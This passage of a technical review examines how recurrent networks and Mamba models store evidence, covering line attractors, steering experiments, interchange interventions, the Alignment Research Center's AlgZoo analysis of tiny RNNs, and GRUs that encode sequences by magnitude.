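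Agarwal and colleagues' explanation that the LSTM failed because of its "fixed gating" is also doubtful. An LSTM's gates depend on both the current input and the previous hidden state, while the gates in a Mamba layer depend only on that layer's input. The failure may instead have occurred because nine stacked LSTM layers are hard to train. Agarwal and colleagues limit the claim to their training protocol.

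In Mamba, the final layer's activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state of the HMM, and the certainty of the belief varied within each cluster. This resembles a simplex with five corners. Agarwal and colleagues examined these activations but not the recurrent state $h_t$, and they did not look for slow points. Their result is therefore good evidence that Mamba computes something close to the belief, but weaker evidence about where the model stores that belief.

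They also fitted linear probes for the belief's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The probes explained 40% of the variance in Mamba and 0.4% in the LSTM. But entropy is a poor target for a linear probe. With two causes, entropy is zero at both ends of the probability scale and highest in the middle, so a linear probe could explain none of its variance even if the network stored the probability perfectly along a line. Probing for the five probabilities directly, as Shai and colleagues did with their transformer, would be more informative.

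### Steering and the pull of the first token

Researchers can also steer a model by changing its activations while it runs. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, identified layer 20 of the same 130-million-parameter Mamba as a bottleneck. Removing it changed the model's predictions far more than removing either neighboring layer. They traced much of this effect to the bias that sets the layer's default step size, which determines how long its state lasts. Multiplying selected activations in the bottleneck layers by 5 or 2 raised benchmark scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models.

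The screening step selected most of the layer, keeping 668 of its 768 activation subspaces (87%), and Mohan and colleagues amplified 590 of those. The size of the benefit is unclear. They report their largest gain, 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, but their comparison of steering targets shows 72.5% on that benchmark both with and without steering.

None of these experiments varied the evidence for a class, so they don't locate a stored total of that evidence. Locating one would require shifting the hidden state toward one class and checking whether the model's answer changes, as Radford and colleagues did with the sentiment neuron.

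Work on position is more directly relevant, because an evidence counter should weight early and late words equally. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how strongly each output of the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B depends on each earlier token. In the late layers, the outputs depended mostly on the first token. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the vectors of later tokens converge toward the direction of the first token or its opposite. This convergence happens from layer to layer, not along the text, so the theorem doesn't describe how a single layer loses evidence. If the effect also occurs in classifiers, much of the readout's input could reflect how the text begins, regardless of the evidence that follows. It might also partly explain why Wagh and Singh's final states are similar, though nobody has tested this.

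Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, report nearly the opposite. They used Mamba's matrices to calculate each token's influence on all later states and outputs, and found a strong bias toward recent tokens in three models. The two studies used different models and measures, so both may be right. Neither found the equal weighting that counting requires, but language modeling doesn't require equal weighting, and a Mamba trained on labels might still learn it.

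### Which earlier findings have been tested

| Finding in GRUs and LSTMs | Evidence in Mamba |
|---|---|
| Words for a class push the state in a consistent direction | None found |
| Slow points form a line for two classes and a simplex for more | None found. Five clusters on an HMM task (Agarwal and colleagues) suggest a simplex but are not slow points |
| A few slow modes store the evidence | Slow decay is present before training, but nobody has linked particular modes to class evidence |
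| Word counts predict the number of dimensions | None found |
| Readout vectors line up with the stored evidence | None found. Wagh and Singh trained new readouts on a frozen model |
| Modifiers such as "not" push the state into a separate plane | None found |

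## How completely can such a network be explained?

Even for GRUs and LSTMs, describing the hidden states may explain only part of what the network does. An explanation can aim to describe the geometry of the hidden states, meaning their shape and the directions in which words move them. It can also aim to predict how an intervention on the hidden state will change the answer, or to derive the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on test examples.

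The hand-built counter for the toy language allows all three. Its weights make each logit equal to a word count, so it must classify every phrase without a tie correctly. The same reasoning works if the weights are slightly off. Suppose a two-class version adds 1.1 for each evid₁ and 1 for each evid₂. It would still correctly classify every ten-word phrase without a tie. The shortest phrase it gets clearly wrong has 23 words, eleven of them evid₁ and twelve evid₂, because eleven steps of 1.1 add up to 12.1. It would get about 2% of 175-word phrases wrong if they were drawn evenly from the possible score vectors, but a plot of its states on ten-word phrases would give little hint of these errors.

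A GRU with 128 units has about 50,000 recurrent weights, and nobody appears to have derived the accuracy of an evidence-counting GRU from its weights. Studies that do more than describe the geometry of the hidden states have mostly used interventions.

### Changing the hidden state

An interchange intervention swaps hidden states between two runs of the same network. Suppose a two-class counter has class 2 ahead by two, with two more evid₂ words to come. Without the swap, it ends with class 2 ahead by four. If we replace its hidden state with one from another phrase, where class 1 led by three, it should end with class 1 ahead by one. Replacing only the position along the line attractor should have the same effect. If it doesn't, the network also uses information stored elsewhere.

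He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) ran tests like this on 30 GRUs with six units each, trained to output the running parity of six-bit sequences. After a network had read three bits, they replaced the values of some units with those from a run on a different three-bit prefix, then let the network read three more bits. The test succeeded if the output matched the parity of the other prefix followed by the new bits. All 30 networks had 100% accuracy on the task, but the smallest set of units for which the test succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

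A difference in the size of the smallest set doesn't prove that two networks use different algorithms, because a network could store parity along a single direction and spread that direction over two units or four. The size also depends on the 90% threshold. During the training of one network, the smallest set shrank from four units to three when a set of three passed the threshold, although task accuracy was 100% both before and after.

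The number of trials needed to establish such a claim grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true success rate and the threshold. Showing that a set clears 90% therefore takes roughly 25 times as many trials if its true rate is 91% as it does if the rate is 95%. He, Wu and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-2-sized language models with only 100 prompts. When the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, relying on the measured rates alone led to false claims 38% of the time.

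Other interventions test whether a few dimensions of the hidden state are enough. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studied recurrent networks that control an agent. Agents typically needed about 250 steps to settle into good behavior, but only about 50 if they started from a hidden state that already encoded the solution. Keeping the top dimensions of that state, as ranked by a correlation analysis, and randomizing the rest still gave 50 steps. Doing the reverse brought the number back to 250.

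*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studied networks that switched between two clusters of hidden states and attributed the switches to a group of "kick neurons". Silencing these neurons stopped the switches, and strengthening them pushed the hidden state past the opposite cluster. Changing control units left the switching intact.

Interventions also help researchers recover dynamics that they can't observe directly. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) fitted models to simulated systems with known dynamics, including a line attractor. The models came closer to the true dynamics when the data included more interventions. How well a model predicted the system's future was a better sign that it had the right dynamics than how well it reproduced the recorded activity. PCA plots are usually judged by how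 much of the recorded activity they reproduce, so a plot that scores well may still misrepresent the dynamics.

### A network with ten parameters

Deriving a network's accuracy from its weights is so hard that researchers have started with tiny networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for understanding a network completely.

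The networks it has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and pick the position of the second-largest. They are vanilla RNNs with ReLU in place of tanh, no biases and a starting state of zero:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh_{t-1} + Bx_t), \qquad y = Wh_T$$

Like a text classifier, such a network gives its output only after the last input. The smallest has two units and reads two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network only has to compare them. On normally distributed inputs, it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

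To see why, we can first simplify the weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's output by a positive number, and dividing the weights that read it by the same number, leaves the logits unchanged. This makes it possible to set the input weights to 1 and −1. The recurrent weights then have the form

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} -a & b \\ c & -d \end{pmatrix}$$

where $a$ and $d$ lie between 0 and 1, and $b$ and $c$ are at least 1. Let $\Delta$ be the second logit minus the first. It should be positive when $x_1 > x_2$. The output weights make it equal to $q$ times the second unit minus $p$ times the first, with $p$ and $q$ positive.

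A positive $x_1$ switches on only the first unit, and a negative $x_1$ only the second. At the next step, one or both units can be on. These cases divide the plane of possible inputs into six regions, and $\Delta$ is linear in each.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Units on at the end | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below $ax_1$ | Second | $q(cx_1 - x_2)$ |
| Positive | Between $ax_1$ and $cx_1$ | Both | $(pa+qc)x_1 - (p+q)x_2$ |
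| Positive | Above $cx_1$ | First | $p(ax_1 - x_2)$ |
| Negative | Above $dx_1$ | First | $p(bx_1 - x_2)$ |
| Negative | Between $bx_1$ and $dx_1$ | Both | $(pb+qd)x_1 - (p+q)x_2$ |
| Negative | Below $bx_1$ | Second | $q(dx_1 - x_2)$ |

In the four pieces where only one unit is on, the network is always right. In the third row, for example, $x_2$ must be the larger number because $c$ is at least 1, and $\Delta$ is negative because $a$ is at most 1.

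Mistakes can therefore happen only in the two pieces where both units are on, which surround the line $x_1 = x_2$. The network gets every input there right only if the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in size. In the trained network, they agree to within about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. If the coefficient of $x_1$ is too large by that amount, $\Delta$ is slightly positive for the inputs 1 and 1.0002, and the network picks the second number although the first is smaller.

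The error rate follows from the angle between the network's boundary and the correct one. A boundary with a slope of 1 + 1/2,048 is 1/4,096 of a radian away from the correct line, $x_1 = x_2$. Inputs within this angle are misclassified on both sides of the origin, so the wrongly classified directions cover about 1/2,048 of a radian in total. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is this total divided by $2\pi$, or about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to that.

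The analysis also leads to a perfect network, with weights

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the inputs 3 and 1, the first hidden state is (3, 0). Multiplying by $U$ gives (−3, 3), adding the second input gives (−2, 2), and ReLU turns this into (0, 2). The logits are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. For any two inputs, the logits are $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 - x_2$, so the answer is right whenever the numbers differ.

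### How the center tests an explanation

The Alignment Research Center explains a network's performance by deducing an estimate of its accuracy from the network's structure. It calls this a mechanistic estimate, and judges such estimates in two ways.

One test is to compare the estimate with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the mistakes. A good mechanistic estimate should have a squared error no larger than sampling's for the same amount of computing. The estimate for the ten-parameter network easily meets this standard, because a handful of operations gives a precision that would take tens of thousands of samples. The center argues in *Competing with sampling* that beating sampling is a concrete goal with direct uses in AI safety. Sampling is weakest when failures are rare. If a network fails once in a million inputs, a thousand samples will almost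 certainly show no failures.

The center's stricter test is surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much the explanation had to find out by checking the weights, plus whatever remains surprising about the accuracy afterward. For the ten-parameter network, the signs of the weights and the sizes of the recurrent ones cost 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in the four one-unit pieces costs 4, and finding two near-equalities to one part in $2^{11}$ costs 22. The total is 40. (The formulas in the table suggest that 36 would do, because the four comparisons follow from the ranges of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.)

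An explanation counts as complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. That number is hard to measure, but it can't exceed the size of the weights, which is 320 bits for ten 32-bit numbers. The center considers 40 bits a plausible match, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal.

Going through the linear pieces one by one stops working for longer sequences. Each ReLU unit is either on or off at each step, so two units over two steps allow at most 16 patterns, of which six occur. Sixteen units over ten steps allow up to $2^{160}$, or about $10^{48}$. Most of these patterns can never occur, but the number that can grows exponentially with sequence length. Even at one bit per piece, an explanation covering every piece would soon be longer than the 13,824 bits in the weights of a 432-parameter network,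 and going through the pieces would be far slower than sampling.

Research on compact proofs uses a similar standard, except that a proof must guarantee its result, while a mechanistic estimate only has to be close. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains that one can always prove how well a network does on a dataset by running it on every example. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a tighter bound with the same amount of computing, or the same bound with less.

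### From 32 parameters to 432

The center analyzed three of its second-largest networks in detail.

| Parameters | Units | Numbers in sequence | Accuracy | Best hand-built version | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 units | None that matches sampling |

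For the 32-parameter network, approximate symmetries in the weights reduced the number of cases to check. The center thinks it more or less understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

In the 432-parameter network, the researchers looked for units with recognizable roles. Units 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit that tracks the largest number so far. With slightly idealized weights, their update is

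$$u_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 + u_4), \qquad u_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - u_2 - u_4)$$

Unit 2 holds the maximum up to the previous input, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest input exceeds it.

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The sum is the running maximum (or zero, if every number so far is negative). Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 holds the running maximum minus the newest input. Units 6 and 1 hold nearly the same value, but leave one recent number out of the maximum. These features help because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The hand-built version computes a leave-one-out maximum for all ten positions.

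That accounts for five units. Most of the other eleven have dense connections, and the center could not match most of the trained units to those in its hand-built version. The idealized weights also introduce errors that grow as the features become more complex. So the researchers know what several units do, but they can't work out from this why the accuracy is 95.3% rather than, say, 90%.

When the input to the running-maximum circuit is zero, every state with $u_4 = 0$ and a positive $u_2$ is a fixed point, and other states reach this line in one step. The circuit therefore has a line attractor, like a sentiment classifier, but a new input replaces the stored number instead of adding to it. A search for fixed points would find a line in both cases, so telling a counter from a maximum tracker requires measurements of how inputs move the state, such as the deflections that Maheswaranathan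 and colleagues calculated.

### Attempts on the larger network

The center challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. Two readers made partial progress in replies to the *AlgZoo* post.

One analysis modeled units 1, 6, 7 and 8 as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This model explained 99.2% of the variance in the quantities it described, though only about 95% in some subsets. It left out most of the other units and did not explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

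The other reader, Martin Keane, found that setting all inputs except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%, so the smaller numbers seem to cause the mistakes. Removing almost any unit lowered accuracy sharply. Keane also found that the hidden state follows a spiral over time, and that the readout converts the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller shift in the state shows whether the largest or the second-largest number came first.

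Keane then worked out which units are on at each step after the two large inputs. With that pattern fixed, the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single matrix, which differs for each pair of positions. When the largest number came first, the largest eigenvalue of this matrix had a magnitude between 0.76 and 1.05. When the largest number came second, the range was 1.37 to 2.91, so the network handles the two orders differently.

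Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane described more structure in the replies but gave no estimate, and nobody appears to have published one since.

The center has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of feedforward networks with random weights. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of the units' values layer by layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, a public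 contest run with the center, covers the same kind of problem.

The method relies on the values in a random network staying close to a normal distribution. Training can create specific, important departures from that distribution, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* predicts that these will be much harder to handle. Recurrence adds a further difficulty because the theory assumes that each layer has independent weights, while a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step.

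### Codes that use size instead of direction

Even a description of the geometry can miss what a network stores. The studies of evidence counting looked for directions, such as one per class. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found small GRUs that distinguish items by magnitude rather than direction. The networks read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, then had to repeat them in order. GRUs with 48 units repeated 95% of sequences without error, and those with 128 or more repeated essentially all of them.

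To find out how the network stores a sequence, the researchers tried to edit one remembered token in the final hidden state and checked whether the network then produced the edited sequence. They compared three hypotheses: the network uses a separate set of directions for each position, a separate set for each pair of neighboring tokens, or a different magnitude for each position.

| Hypothesis | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
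|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Directions for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Size for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Only the last hypothesis worked in the smallest networks. Their gates close gradually over the sequence, so each token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution, receives it back as input, subtracts that contribution from the state and does the same with the next largest. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

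For example, suppose the state has two numbers, token A is (1, 0) and token B is (0, 1). The state is the sum of the tokens after the first is multiplied by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, so the sequence A, B, A gives (1.01, 0.1). The first entry is larger, so the first token is A, and subtracting A leaves (0.01, 0.1). The second entry is then larger, so the second token is B, and subtracting 0.1 times B leaves (0.01, 0), so the third token is A.

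The states for all eight possible three-token sequences lie on one straight line. A linear probe can only split this line at one point, so it can identify the first token every time, but the second in at most six of the eight sequences and the third in at most five. PCA does no better, because a single dimension would explain 100% of the variance and the plot would show two clusters, one for each possible first token. The third token accounts for about 0.01% of the variance, so most researchers would mistake its effect for noise.

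The trained 64-unit GRUs behaved the same way. Neither a linear probe nor a small nonlinear network could recover the whole sequence at once from the final state, but a probe designed to remove the tokens one at a time was about 98% accurate.

An evidence counter is unlikely to depend on such a code. There are about 20 trillion sequences of nine tokens from 30 symbols, and the repeat task requires the network to distinguish them all, while classification requires only the relative score. The code also needs a decoder that can remove each token from the state after reading it, whereas a classifier's linear readout is applied only once. Consistent with this, Csordás and colleagues found that small GRUs trained without their outputs fed back in used separate directions instead.

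Still, a classifier could hold faint traces of word order that a plot of its states would not show. A counter whose value decays slowly gives slightly different final states for "good, bad" and "bad, good". These traces would matter mainly when the evidence for the two classes is nearly balanced.

A successful intervention doesn't show that the description behind it is the only one that would have worked. For the GRUs with 1,024 units in the table, edits based on separate directions worked every time, but edits based on size worked 94% of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also close their gates in sequence, which the size-based edit can imitate.

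### Explanation or summary?

A low-dimensional description is arguably an explanation, rather than just a summary, because it predicts results that were not used to construct it. Word counts predicted the number of dimensions in the networks of Aitken and colleagues, and removing three directions from the Yelp GRU eliminated its handling of negation. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) likewise reports that clamping a network's low-dimensional activity (holding it at chosen values) showed that this activity was causally important.

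The same paper also found that simple activity need not come from simple wiring. Other patterns of connections, spread over the same units, helped the networks stay precise and generalize, even though they may hardly change the main trajectories. A researcher who looked only at those trajectories would miss them. This may also partly explain why the linearized sentiment network drifted from the real one over whole reviews.

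The share of variance that a simplified picture of a network captures is a poor guide to how much the missing part affects the network's decisions. Suppose a picture captures 97% of the variance in a two-class network's final states on ten-word phrases, drawn evenly from the possible score vectors. If the other 3% were random and lay along the readout direction, it would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 evidence words, enough to reverse about 11% of the decisions with a lead of one word, but it would reverse none if it lay in directions that don't affect the readout. The reply that explained 99.2% of the variance in parts of the 432-parameter network had the same weakness, because it gave no way to tell how often the network would be wrong.

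The position along the line attractor is a good explanation of why a network called a clearly negative review negative, and the remaining details hardly matter for that purpose. Predicting how often the network will fail, or on which reviews, also requires an account of the errors in the line-attractor description. For an evidence counter, that account would have to cover the drift between words, the variation in each word's deflection and the part of the state outside the description that still reaches the readout. This may be easier than the center's challenge, because a counter repeats nearly the same step for every word. But the 432-parameter network shows that knowing what several units do can still leave the error rate unexplained.
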